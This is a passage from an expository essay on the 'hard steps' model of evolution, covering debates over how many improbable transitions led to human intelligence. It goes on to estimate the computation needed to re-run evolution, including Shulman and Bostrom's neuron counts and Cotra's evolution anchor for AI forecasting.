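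Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has probably happened since the split from chimpanzees. This is somewhat encouraging for engineers, who don't need to repeat the origin of life or of complex cells. But the example assumes that our own arrival was a hard step, and the dates would look the same whether that step had a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening. The model is therefore evidence against a long series of hard steps between apes and people, but not against a single extremely improbable one.

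Some kinds of luck don't affect the dates of evolutionary events. Hanson and colleagues describe "try-once" steps, which succeed or fail immediately and can't be attempted again. Shulman and Bostrom give an example relevant to AI. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but most designs can't be scaled up to human-level intelligence, and whichever design comes first takes over the niches that a better one would need. Only a few planets would then get a suitable design, but their histories would look ordinary.

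### How many hard steps?

The simplest way to estimate *n* is to set the time left equal to its average, *T*/(*n* + 1). Rearranging gives *n* as the time already used divided by the time left. The result has changed as climate scientists have revised their estimates of the time left.

In 1983 Carter assumed that Earth would stay habitable for the Sun's hydrogen-burning lifetime of about 10 billion years. Nearly half of that time had passed, which suggested one or two hard steps. In 1992 Ken Caldeira and James Kasting calculated that plants would run out of carbon dioxide in about 0.9 billion years, and most later models gave similar dates. Because this left only about a billion years, estimates of *n* rose. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, Andrew Watson found in 2008 that four steps fitted best, and David Waltham showed in 2017 that as many as 12 were within a 95 percent confidence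 interval.

Carter later revised his estimate to five or six steps. He pointed to five major changes that seemed about evenly spaced in the fossil record: photosynthesizing bacteria 3.5 billion years ago, complex cells perhaps 2.5 billion years ago, sex 1.2 billion years ago, large animals 0.6 billion years ago, and then civilization. The origin of life would be a sixth step if it happened on Mars, which may have been habitable earlier than Earth, and if meteorites then carried microbes here. If life began on Earth, it seems to have appeared too quickly to be a hard step.

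The even spacing is weaker evidence than it looks. The model predicts equal gaps only on average, and actual gaps should be quite irregular. The fossil record also has enough milestones to pick out an evenly spaced set, and several of Carter's dates are disputed. In 1998 Hanson drew up a different list, with seven to nine hard steps about 0.3 billion years apart. His list implied that Earth would remain habitable for only about another 0.3 billion years, less than in nearly all climate models.

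The most recent models have lowered the estimate of *n* again. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* lists a dozen earlier estimates of how long land plants have left, from 0.1 to 1.3 billion years. Its own upper estimate is 1.86 billion years, based on evidence that rock weathering, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, depends less on temperature than earlier models assumed. With 4.4 billion years elapsed, *n* is 2.4 if 1.86 billion years remain and about 9 if 0.5 billion remain. Carter wrote in 2007 that two steps would be more likely than five or six if at least 2 billion years remained.

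The estimate can also change greatly if it is based on a gap other than the time left. Hanson and colleagues use a habitable period of about 5.4 billion years. They get 3.9 hard steps from the 1.1 billion years they assume are left, and 12.5, with a range of 5.7 to 26, from the roughly 0.4 billion years that life took to appear. They settle on 6 as a middle estimate, but the second calculation makes sense only if the origin of life was itself hard. If it was easy, its speed is not evidence of how many hard steps came later.

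Unavoidable delays also lower the estimate. If oxygen took two of the 4.4 billion years to build up, only 2.4 billion were available for hard steps, and with 1.1 billion left, *n* is about 2. Mills and colleagues think such waits could explain the whole delay without any hard steps. In *Life Without Hard Steps?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that it would then be a remarkable coincidence for the past gaps to be about as long as the time left.

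### Estimating the rates instead

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reversed the earlier approach, which assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. They chose up to four transitions and asked how hard each one was. The four were the origin of life, complex cells, sex, and human intelligence with language. They chose these because biologists are very unsure how likely each one was and because our own evolution depended on all of them.

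In the main version of the model, Earth becomes habitable 4.2 billion years ago, life appears 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells 1.8 billion, sex 1.2 billion, and intelligence about now. Earth remains habitable for complex life for another billion years. The expected wait for each transition is unknown, so for every combination of expected waits, the model calculates how likely the observed dates are. To correct for observer selection, it then divides that likelihood by the chance that all the transitions finish before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

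Very long expected waits would look almost impossible without that correction, but with it their likelihood levels off above zero as the wait grows. If a transition took a billion years, the dates are strong evidence against an expected wait of 100 million years, but they fit an expected wait of a million billion years about as well as one of a billion billion years.

The model also needs a prior, a set of probabilities assigned to the waits before the dates are considered. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues spread theirs evenly over powers of ten, from about five minutes (roughly the time a fast bacterium might take to divide) to 10¹⁰ billion years. The table gives the probability that the success rate per planet, starting from a lifeless Earth, is above various levels.

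| Transitions included | Above 1 in 100, before using the dates | Above 1 in 100 | Above 1 in 10¹² | Above 1 in 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% | 68% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.22% | 5.9% | 30% |
| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% | 11% |

With all four transitions, there is an 89 percent probability that fewer than one planet in 10²⁴ succeeds, which would probably leave us alone in the observable universe.

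They tested whether oxygen could change this. In one version, vertebrates could not colonize land until oxygen reached high levels 0.8 billion years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates had colonized land, 0.34 billion years ago. Both transitions then look much faster. Even so, more than 60 percent of the probability stayed on success rates below 1 in 10¹², because waits of a few hundred million years are still not short compared with the billion years left.

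Uncertainty about the dates matters more. In a model with only life and complex cells, the probability that the success rate is above 1 in 100 is 4 percent if the dates are fixed. It rises to 16 percent if life may have appeared at any time in the first 900 million years after Earth became habitable and the date of complex cells is also uncertain.

### How much of the answer is the prior?

Counting powers of ten roughly reproduces the table's second column of percentages. The dates rule out expected waits much shorter than a billion years. Above that, the prior covers ten powers of ten, and only the lowest, from 1 billion to 10 billion years, gives a transition a reasonable chance of happening in time. If the dates fit all ten equally well, each transition has about a 1 in 10 chance of being in the lowest. The chance that every transition is in the lowest is then 1 percent for two transitions,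 0.1 percent for three and 0.01 percent for four. The published figures are two to three times as high.

If the prior had extended to 10¹⁰⁰ billion years, the same count would give 1 in 100 million for four transitions, with no change in the evidence. Adding a transition to the list also lowers the answer almost automatically, so the estimate depends on whether sex was a separate unlikely transition or came with complex cells.

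Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that any upper limit on the wait is controversial, so they calculated how low it would have to be to reverse their conclusion. With two, three and four transitions, the limit would have to be about 16 billion, 6 billion and 4 billion years for an even chance that the success rate is above 1 in 10, and about 1,300 billion, 40 billion and 16 billion years for a 10 percent chance. They consider limits this low excessively conservative. The 4-billion-year limit is shorter than the habitable period, so it amounts to assuming that there were no hard steps.

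They are right that nobody knows enough to impose such limits on all four transitions. But an even spread over powers of ten isn't neutral either. It makes an expected wait of 10¹⁰ billion years for language as plausible as one of 10 billion years, and a biologist who thinks selection favoured language gradually has a reason to disagree. No alternative is obviously neutral. A prior spread evenly over the waits themselves, up to 10¹⁰ billion years, would make extremely long waits almost certain, while one spread evenly over the rates could make waits of less than ten years almost certain.

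In 2020 the astronomer David Kipping analysed the timing of life and intelligence with a different kind of prior, one balanced between high and low chances of success within the habitable period. He found odds of at least 3 to 1 that life starts quickly on planets like the early Earth, but only 3 to 2 that intelligence is rare. His prior gives almost no weight to chances as small as 1 in 10¹², which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' prior weights heavily. In both analyses, life's early start is more encouraging than our late arrival. Their estimates of how rare intelligence is differ mainly because of their different priors on how improbable a step can be.

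### What a second origin would do

A second independent origin would be much stronger evidence than a better date. Suppose a transition has an expected wait of β, and a period τ was available for it to happen again. The chance of at least one more origin in that time is

1 − e^(−τ/β)

which is about τ/β when β is much longer than τ. Each tenfold increase in the expected wait therefore makes a second origin about ten times less likely. In the rough count above, the ten powers of ten were equally plausible. After a second origin, the lowest would have about 90 percent of the probability.

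Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that multicellular life evolved more than 40 times, so it can't have been extremely unlikely. By contrast, discovering that complex cells already existed 3 billion years ago would not rule out an expected wait of more than 1,000 billion years for them to evolve. An early date for life would be decisive only if it fell within about 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable. The intelligence of crows and parrots, which evolved separately from ours, is therefore better evidence than any date for the stretch of evolution it covers.

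Other stars provide a different test of the model. Small red stars last about a trillion years, some 200 times as long as Earth's habitable period. If their planets were as suitable for life as Earth, each would be about 200² or 40,000 times as likely as Earth to produce intelligence with two hard steps, and over a billion times as likely with four. Observers should then expect to find themselves orbiting a red star. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that something makes those planets unsuitable for complex life. Astronomers may be able to check this. Hanson and colleagues suggest instead that expanding civilizations will fill the universe long before intelligence has had time to evolve on most such planets, so any species that evolves independently has to appear early. If the planets of red stars prove habitable and no such civilizations exist, the hard-steps model will be difficult to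 defend.

### When progress can be lost

The basic model assumes that a step, once taken, is permanent. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, let catastrophes undo steps. One version had six hard steps, each with an expected wait of 1,000 times the habitable period, and a catastrophe could destroy early life until it completed the third step. When catastrophes were frequent, about 100 per habitable period, the first three steps happened close together on planets that completed all six. The other three were spread evenly over the remaining time.

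On planets that produced observers, the vulnerable steps tended to happen quickly, because where they were slow, a catastrophe usually erased the progress first. This pattern doesn't require any catastrophes on the successful planets, since the risk alone is enough to create it.

This weakens one of the model's most useful results. Watson argued that the first few transitions in the history of life happened too close together for more than one to be hard, but if early life was fragile, they could all have been hard. Recent transitions could also have been hard despite happening close together, because large-brained animals are easier to wipe out than land animals in general, which are easier to wipe out than complex life as a whole. When Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall made life more vulnerable at later steps, the gaps between hard steps shrank towards the present. Dead ends had a similar effect,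 because a step that must happen before a rival lineage takes over the niche also has to happen quickly.

More than one hard step could therefore have happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, but only if something threatened to erase the first step within a few million years. Asteroid impacts as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs are far too rare, but small ape populations might ordinarily go extinct often enough. Shulman and Bostrom think plausible catastrophe rates weaken the original argument only to a limited extent, because a longer interval between disasters also gives more time for the next hard step.

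Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall also tested whether catastrophes, such as gamma-ray bursts from exploding stars, could fully explain our late arrival. They assumed five steps that each took a tenth of the habitable period on average, so a planet without catastrophes had a 97 percent chance of producing intelligence. Frequent catastrophes that became rarer over time delayed the later steps, but the steps that catastrophes couldn't undo still happened early. On Earth, complex cells took well over a billion years to appear, in oceans where gamma-ray bursts would have done relatively little harm. Fossils also don't show land vertebrates repeatedly evolving and dying out before the lineage that led to us.

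## Explanations of late and unique transitions without improbable steps

Slow changes in the Earth might explain our late arrival, which catastrophes do not explain well. In a February 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Mills and colleagues propose that no step on the way to humans was improbable. On their account, several steps came late because the planet was unsuitable for them earlier, and they look unique for reasons that may be unrelated to difficulty.

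### Five steps that seem to have happened once

Mills and colleagues began with eight earlier lists of hard steps. The origin of life and the origin of humans appear on all eight, complex cells on six, oxygen-producing photosynthesis on five, and animals on four. They took these five as their candidate hard steps. Each is represented by only one living group, which biologists usually take as a sign that an innovation is improbable.

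A trait can also look unique because every other lineage that had it died out. John Barrow and Frank Tipler, who drew up one of the lists in 1986, tried to guard against this by counting only traits that depend on several genes. They argued that a lineage is unlikely to lose such a trait without leaving traces in its descendants, but a lineage that died out has no descendants to carry those traces.

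On the firmest dates, neighbouring steps are 0.84 billion years apart on average. The shortest gap is 0.5–0.6 billion years and the longest 1.1–1.4 billion, depending on which fossils count as the first complex cells. Mills and colleagues concede that this even spacing seems to support the model they are questioning, but it supports the model less than they allow. The average is just the time since the first firm evidence of life, divided by four, and these dates, like those on Carter's list, are more evenly spaced than the model predicts. If three events fall at random within 3.4 billion years, all four gaps will be at least half a billion years only about 7 percent of the time.

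### Lost evidence

In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij asked whether innovations that seem unique might have evolved several times, with only one instance surviving. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, he reviewed 23 innovations that biologists thought were unique, including the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, and 55 that had evolved repeatedly. The seemingly unique ones were significantly more likely to be over 540 million years old.

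He also looked at groups that had evolved a repeated innovation fairly recently, such as a shell tooth that some sea snails use to attack prey. Of the groups with a fossil record, 50 to 75 percent contained five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily die out. Two origins can also look like one if they happened in close relatives or at nearly the same time, because later mutations may have made the lineages impossible to tell apart.

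How much this matters depends on how often a new lineage survives. Suppose an innovation arose ten times, and each lineage had a 5 percent chance of leaving descendants that biologists can recognize today. If any lineage survived, there would be about a 79 percent chance that only one did, so a single surviving group would be weak evidence that the innovation was rare. If each lineage had a 50 percent chance instead, ten origins would leave exactly one survivor only about 1 percent of the time, and uniqueness would be good evidence of rarity. Nobody knows the survival rate for lineages two billion years old. Vermeij's age pattern is consistent with heavy losses, but it would also appear if the oldest innovations were the hardest to evolve.

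The amoeba group *Paulinella* shows how easily a second origin could disappear. Plants and nearly all algae photosynthesize with plastids, structures inside their cells that descend from a cyanobacterium, a kind of photosynthesizing bacterium. Another cell took in that bacterium at least 1.5 billion years ago, and biologists long treated the event as unique. But an ancestor of some *Paulinella* species took in a different cyanobacterium much later. *Paulinella acadia sp. nov., a New Photosynthetic Species* (Pardasani, Palka et al., 2025) dates this to around 60–200 million years ago. In *Dating the Origin and Spread of Plastids and Chromatophores*, four molecular clocks place it before 292–266 million years ago and two place it at 118–67 million years ago.

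The captured bacterium has become a working part of the cell. It has lost about two thirds of its original genes, as *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* explains. It divides in step with its host and receives proteins that the host makes. The arrangement has not been very successful so far. *Evidence of a putative CO2 delivery system to the chromatophore* reports that these amoebae take five to seven days to double in number and grow only in dim light, while free-living relatives of the captured bacterium can double more than once a day.

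Biologists knew of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species until Pardasani and colleagues found a fourth, while the older plastid lineage has 450,000–500,000 species. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, its fossils would almost certainly not have shown us that plastids had originated twice. Mills and colleagues suggest that some puzzling fossils from 2.5–0.54 billion years ago could likewise be the remains of organisms that resembled complex cells but arose from separate mergers of bacteria and archaea.

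That is possible, but nobody has identified such a fossil. *Paulinella* is also poor evidence about how complex cells arose, since its ancestors were already complex cells. It does show that capturing a plastid isn't astronomically improbable for a cell of that kind. Humans don't descend from *Paulinella*, so observer selection didn't require the second capture.

### Incumbents

The first lineage to evolve something can prevent others from following. Biologists call this incumbency or a priority effect. Darwin used the idea in a letter to explain why life doesn't keep arising from scratch, writing that any new living matter "would be instantly devoured or absorbed".

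The best-studied case is phototrophy, the use of light for energy, which evolved exactly twice. Both systems move protons across a membrane, and the cell uses the resulting charge as a source of energy. One system uses chlorophyll in a large complex of proteins and pigments, and typically moves two to four protons for each photon it absorbs. The other uses a pigment called retinal in a single protein less than a fifth as large, and moves one proton per photon.

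*Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff, 2026) models how much energy the chlorophyll and retinal systems yield at different light levels. The chlorophyll system does better in dim light because it gets more energy from each photon, while the retinal system does better in bright light because it gets more from each unit of protein. The two are equal at about 5 percent of full equatorial sunlight, close to the level above which retinal is unusually common in the ocean. A new system would start out inefficient, so at any light level it would have to compete with a better one.

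Burnetti and colleagues infer that retinal systems evolved before chlorophyll systems. Chlorophyll systems can use light to build living matter from carbon dioxide, which retinal systems can't do. Even a crude early chlorophyll system would have had this advantage, which would explain why the older system didn't block it.

The model explains well why a third system would fail, but it doesn't measure how often one appears. It also concerns light harvesting in general, whereas the candidate hard step is oxygen-producing photosynthesis, which arose only once, among bacteria that already had chlorophyll. Tim Lenton and Andrew Watson have speculated that the first oxygen producers outcompeted potential rivals before those rivals had perfected the chemistry. The idea is more contentious for complex cells. Austin Booth and Ford Doolittle, who accept that there may have been other near-complex cells,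 called it "ecologically naive" to suppose that our ancestors drove them all to extinction.

If incumbents hold back new traits, those traits should appear more often when there are fewer incumbents. UC Davis describes a later study of 96 new traits in molluscs. Of these, 46 arose in the group's first 96 million years and 50 in the next 444 million, with smaller peaks after mass extinctions. This fits incumbency, though the researchers themselves suggested that harsh conditions after an extinction favour unusual bodies.

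A successful lineage may also destroy the conditions in which it arose, which Dirk Schulze-Makuch and William Bains call "pulling up the ladder". Life probably needed an oxygen-free environment to start, and its descendants later added oxygen to the air. That would prevent life from starting again today, but life had already existed for over a billion years before oxygen rose permanently. Only incumbency, lost evidence, or an improbable origin could explain why no second form of life survives from that period.

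Incumbency and pulling up the ladder can operate only after the first success, so they might explain why complex cells evolved only once, but not why those cells took some two billion years to evolve.

### Waiting for oxygen

Carter considered the possibility that intelligence evolves quickly and something delayed it on Earth, but found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for a long delay. Mills and colleagues argue that geologists know of several possible reasons. Their main example is oxygen, which was almost absent from the air for the first half of Earth's history and did not settle near its present level until 420–400 million years ago.

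| Step | Oxygen needed, compared with today | When the air had enough |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001–0.4% | since 2.4–2.2 billion years ago, perhaps earlier |
| Animals | roughly 0.1–1%, poorly known | disputed |
| Long-term human settlement | 53–59% | lastingly since 420–400 million years ago |
| Open fires | at least 87.8% | around the same time |

The figure for people comes from the highest-altitude settlements. By this measure, Earth has been fit for humans for only about the last 9 percent of its history. Any species that needs fire to develop industry would have had to wait until about the same time.

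The evidence is less clear for animals. Some geologists think there was enough oxygen hundreds of millions of years before the first animal fossils, while others think it reached the level animals needed only shortly before. In an experiment with yeast that grows in clusters, the clusters grew larger with no oxygen and with 72 percent of today's level, but stayed close to their original size at 27 percent, so a little oxygen may limit body size. But yeast may be a poor stand-in for the ancestors of animals, which probably had whip-like tails that could stir oxygen-rich water towards them.

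Oxygen can't explain the timing of the two earliest candidates, which came before it. Life couldn't begin until Earth had oceans and the worst meteorite impacts had ended, between 4.5 and 3.9 billion years ago, and it may have appeared within 200 to 800 million years after that. Cyanobacteria can't grow above about 73°C, and some chemical evidence suggests the early seas were at least that hot, which could have delayed their appearance. But many climate modellers think the seas were between 0 and 40°C. If so, something else, such as a shortage of land and fresh water, would have to explain the delay.

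Mills and colleagues call these periods of suitable conditions windows of habitability. An open window removes an obstacle to an innovation, but the innovation still has to evolve.

### How much a quick response would prove

If evolution usually finds innovations quickly, each should appear soon after the environment first allows it. By Kay, Spang and colleagues' dates, complex cells appeared 0.4–0.7 billion years after oxygen rose. Humans appeared about 0.4 billion years after the air became suitable for them. These waits are short compared with the age of the Earth, but not compared with the billion years or so that it will remain habitable.

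If the window for humans to evolve opened 0.4 billion years ago and will close in a billion years, it lasts 1.4 billion years in all. In the hard-steps model, if one hard step remained when the window opened, about 29 percent of the planets that finish in time would finish as early as Earth did or earlier. If three remained, only about 2 percent would. By this rough calculation, the oxygen dates count against several hard steps in the last 400 million years but hardly against one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found something similar when they added oxygen to their own model.

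The wait is also hard to reconcile with the view that human-level intelligence evolves easily once there is enough oxygen. If the average wait were 50 million years, the chance of waiting 400 million would be about 1 in 3,000. Either the average is in the hundreds of millions of years, or other windows had to open after oxygen's. Mills and colleagues mention several other changing conditions, including nutrients, ozone and sea temperature, but don't determine which of them humans had to wait for.

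A very rare step can seem to happen quickly if the window for it is short. Suppose the window stays open for 100 million years and the step takes 100 billion years on average. The step then happens on only about one planet in a thousand, but on those planets it happens an average of about 50 million years after the window opens. Observers there would see a change in the environment, followed shortly by the innovation it allowed.

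Another difficulty is that fossils tend to record when a group became common. *Approaches to Macroevolution* describes long lags between the origin of a trait and the success of the animals that have it. So an innovation that seems to follow a rise in oxygen may have existed in an obscure lineage before the rise.

### Why should the delays match the Sun?

Mills and colleagues claim only to offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have falsified it. Their alternative also involves a coincidence that needs explaining. The build-up of oxygen depended on microbes, volcanoes and perhaps the cooling of Earth's interior, while the end of habitability depends on the Sun, so there is no obvious reason for the two to take similar lengths of time.

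One possible answer is that oxygen rises faster on some planets than it did on Earth, and too late or never on others. If most planets are in the second group, observers will find themselves on the rare planets where oxygen rose in time, often with little time to spare. This is Carter's argument with geology in place of biology, and Mills and colleagues accept that such "geologic" hard steps would preserve a version of his model. They think oxygen's rise was probably not one of them. Estimates of how long oxygen took to accumulate after photosynthesis began range from about 100,000 years to hundreds of millions of years, but even the longest estimates require only time.

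In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson grants that any particular step might have had to wait for the right environment. Besides the coincidence between past gaps and the time left, he points out that we see no alien civilizations. If planets like Earth regularly produce technological species, something must stop nearly all of them from spreading visibly across space, and he complains that the paper never discusses what that is. Mills and colleagues do point out that searches for alien signals have covered very little of the sky. That could explain why we have missed faint radio signals, but it is less convincing for civilizations that rebuild whole galaxies, the kind Hanson has in mind.

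The coincidence with the Sun may need little explanation. Brewer and colleagues describe our position near the end of the habitable window as only "weak evidence" that intelligence arises at a low rate. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, also from 2026, remarks in passing, without new argument, that the criticism of hard steps has weakened the impact of Hanson's model of expanding civilizations.

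In other recent work, Prokopenko and colleagues defend improbable steps on different grounds. They object that the list of five does not include the genetic code or language as separate steps, although Carter's first candidates were the genetic code and a final advance in the brain. Extra oxygen would not obviously make it easier for a code and its interpreter to arise together.

Endres (2025), in *The unreasonable likelihood of being*, sees formidable barriers to the first cell, but his own figures do not settle how hard it was to form. He estimates that a simple cell contains very roughly 10⁹ bits of information. To accumulate that much over 500 million years, early chemistry would have had to gain about 6 × 10⁻⁸ bits per second. He also estimates that it could have supplied about 100 bits per second if none were wasted. Life could therefore have started even if only about one bit in a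 billion was kept, but nobody knows what the real fraction was.

### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Mills and colleagues propose two lines of research on Earth. One is to look harder for second origins and find out whether incumbents could have suppressed them. The other is to measure the oxygen, temperature, nutrients and other conditions each innovation needs, and compare these requirements with when Earth first met them. A clear case of an innovation appearing a billion years after its requirements were met would count against their account, unless lost evidence could explain the gap.

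Other planets offer a cleaner test, because astronomers can observe a planet where a step failed. If the origin of life is hard, few Earth-like planets will have atmospheric gases that indicate life. If life is easy but oxygen-producing photosynthesis is hard, many will have atmospheres like the early Earth's and few will have oxygen. If neither is hard, and oxygen tends to build up by itself, a planet's age should largely determine which kind of atmosphere it has.

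This test provides the least evidence about the steps that matter most for intelligence. Bacteria can oxygenate an atmosphere without complex cells or animals, so a galaxy full of oxygen-rich planets might contain only bacteria. The prediction relevant to intelligence is that signs of technology should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Finding some would be strong evidence, but a failure to find any would be harder to interpret, since civilizations might be common and still be short-lived or hard to detect.

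### Engineers do not wait for oxygen

If the windows account is right, much of the four billion years before humans was spent waiting for Earth's atmosphere to change. Simulated animals don't breathe, so engineers could skip that wait. A re-run of evolution from a suitable starting point would also probably succeed.

Even if the success rate per planet is very low, engineers might then need only a few runs of evolution. Suppose one planet in a million ever gets enough oxygen, and half of those evolve human-level intelligence. The success rate per planet is one in two million, but engineers who start from an oxygen-rich world would need about two runs on average. If every planet had enough oxygen and biology alone made the success rate one in two million, they would need about two million runs.

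Incumbency is also easier to deal with in a computer. Engineers can start a fresh population in an empty world, or shelter a promising newcomer until it can compete. They still have to supply the equivalent of an open window, with conditions in which selection favours each stage towards intelligence. Geologists identified such conditions on Earth only in hindsight, by studying a planet where they had already led to people.

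The alternatives to improbable steps are weakest for the transition from apes to humans. The air had held enough oxygen for hundreds of millions of years before the first apes, so a lack of oxygen doesn't explain why the transition came so late. Billions of years of lost evidence can't explain why only one living species has human language, because language is too recent. The remaining alternative is incumbency, the idea that our ancestors shut out their rivals, which is still disputed.

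## Estimating the computation evolution used

Engineers could use a success rate per planet to estimate how many times they might have to re-run evolution, but they would also need to know how much computation one run takes. Most estimates multiply the number of nerve cells or animals alive at once by the number of operations each performs per second and the number of seconds nervous systems have existed. The product of the first two is a rate in FLOP/s, and multiplying it by the time gives a total in FLOP.

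### Counting neurons

An evolutionary algorithm has to test every candidate, and testing usually takes far more computation than producing them. To test a candidate for intelligence, a computer would plausibly have to simulate its brain as it develops, learns and acts. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons. They assume that about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time and that each has 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly. This is deliberately generous, because most small insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, and they raise the total to 10²⁵ to include birds, reptiles, mammals and the tiny crustaceans called copepods. Before farming, there were fewer than 10⁷ people with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each, so humans had less than a ten-millionth of the total.

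The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, takes 1.2 million FLOP/s. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as Hodgkin–Huxley. Models that treat groups of neurons as single units might take 100 to 1,000 times less than the very simple model, or 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron.

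Shulman and Bostrom then ask how fast a computer would have to be to get through a billion years of evolution in one year. It would have to run a billion times faster than life, so the required speed is the number of neurons, times the cost of each, times 10⁹:

- With the cheapest models: 10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ FLOP/s
- With the most detailed: 10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s

The published range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper figure matches the factors listed for the estimate, but the lower one is a thousand times too small for them. The lower figure would mean simulating a neuron with one operation every 17 minutes.

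The corrected figure also fits better with their conclusion that another century of hardware progress would not be enough. They note that ordinary computers had been getting ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, and that the fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Another century at that pace would reach about 10³¹ FLOP/s, which would be just enough if the published lower figure were right.

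These speeds depend on the one-year deadline, which is arbitrary. A ten-year run would need a tenth of the speed but the same total computation. The totals in the last column are each speed multiplied by the number of seconds in a year, about 3.2 × 10⁷.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as units | 1–10 | 10³⁴–10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
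| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Many compartments | 10⁹–10¹⁰ | 10⁴³–10⁴⁴ | about 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

All ten orders of magnitude in this range come from the choice of how much detail to simulate. Nobody knows how much of a neuron's internal activity a simulation must reproduce for evolution to work on it.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

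The best-known estimate comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, the technical forecast that Karnofsky summarized for laypeople. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her evolution anchor has three factors:

- Time: about 600 million years since the first nervous systems. That is 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounds to 10¹⁶.
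- Population: about 10²¹ animals alive at any moment.
- Rate: about 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal, her guess for a nematode worm. That is roughly one operation per second for each connection between the worm's neurons.

Multiplying the population by the rate gives 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds. The date of the first nervous systems is disputed, but moving it from 600 million to 745 million years ago would raise the total by only about a quarter.

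Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives the anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Cotra's report gives 10⁴¹, as does a summary of it by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

Cotra's figure is close to the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, but this agreement is partly luck. At 302 neurons per worm, 10²¹ nematodes have about 3 × 10²³ neurons, a thirtieth of Shulman and Bostrom's count. Cotra's rate is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, 33 times the rate in their least computationally demanding model, so the two differences cancel. Elsewhere in the report, she assumes that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 10⁴ FLOP/s per neuron. If she had combined that rate with Shulman and Bostrom's neuron count, her total would have been ten thousand times higher.

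### Why worms dominate the sum

A nematode's nervous system performs very little computation, but there are so many nematodes that together they perform more than any large-brained species. Humans come close today. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, compared with 10²⁵ for nematodes. So Astral Codex Ten isn't quite right to call all animals other than nematodes a rounding error, at least for the present.

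Over the whole of evolution, though, humans account for very little of the computation. Ten million people perform 10²² FLOP/s, which adds up to 10³⁵ FLOP over the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed. That is a millionth of the anchor. Tiny animals have probably been abundant for most of the period the anchor covers, which is why Cotra treats the average animal in her sum as a nematode.

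Insect neurons are harder to count. On Shulman and Bostrom's generous count, insects have about three times as many neurons in total as nematodes, but if the average insect has only 3,000 neurons, they have about a tenth as many. Cotra's range for the nematode population, 10²⁰ to 10²², is just as wide. These uncertainties would change the total by at most about an order of magnitude, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computation a neuron does.

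### The anchor's weight and its expected decline

The evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP was one of six ways Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to build transformative AI with the methods of 2020. She didn't think it would probably take that much. Three of the other anchors start with a neural network on the scale of the human brain and differ in the "horizon", roughly how long the network has to act before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it.

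| Anchor | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in one human's brain up to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours to decades | 10³⁸ | 15% |
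| All nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

The evolution anchor is therefore useful mainly as a loose upper bound on the computation needed. Cotra estimated a roughly 90 percent chance that this much computation or less would be enough. One of her reasons was AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Training it took about 10²³ FLOP, which she estimated was less than evolution used in one second. A second of evolution should have produced nothing beyond the first jellyfish-like animals.

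She also gave the anchor a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, with the range extending further below 10⁴¹ than above it. She could have centred it lower, since engineers can avoid some of natural selection's waste, but she didn't, partly to make up for things the sum omits, such as the precursors of neurons.

According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, Cotra also assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years until it reached 0.001 percent of its 2020 level. For the evolution anchor, that floor is 10³⁶ FLOP. Reaching it would take about 17 halvings, or 33 to 50 years. Even the floor is about 50 billion times the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates went into training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

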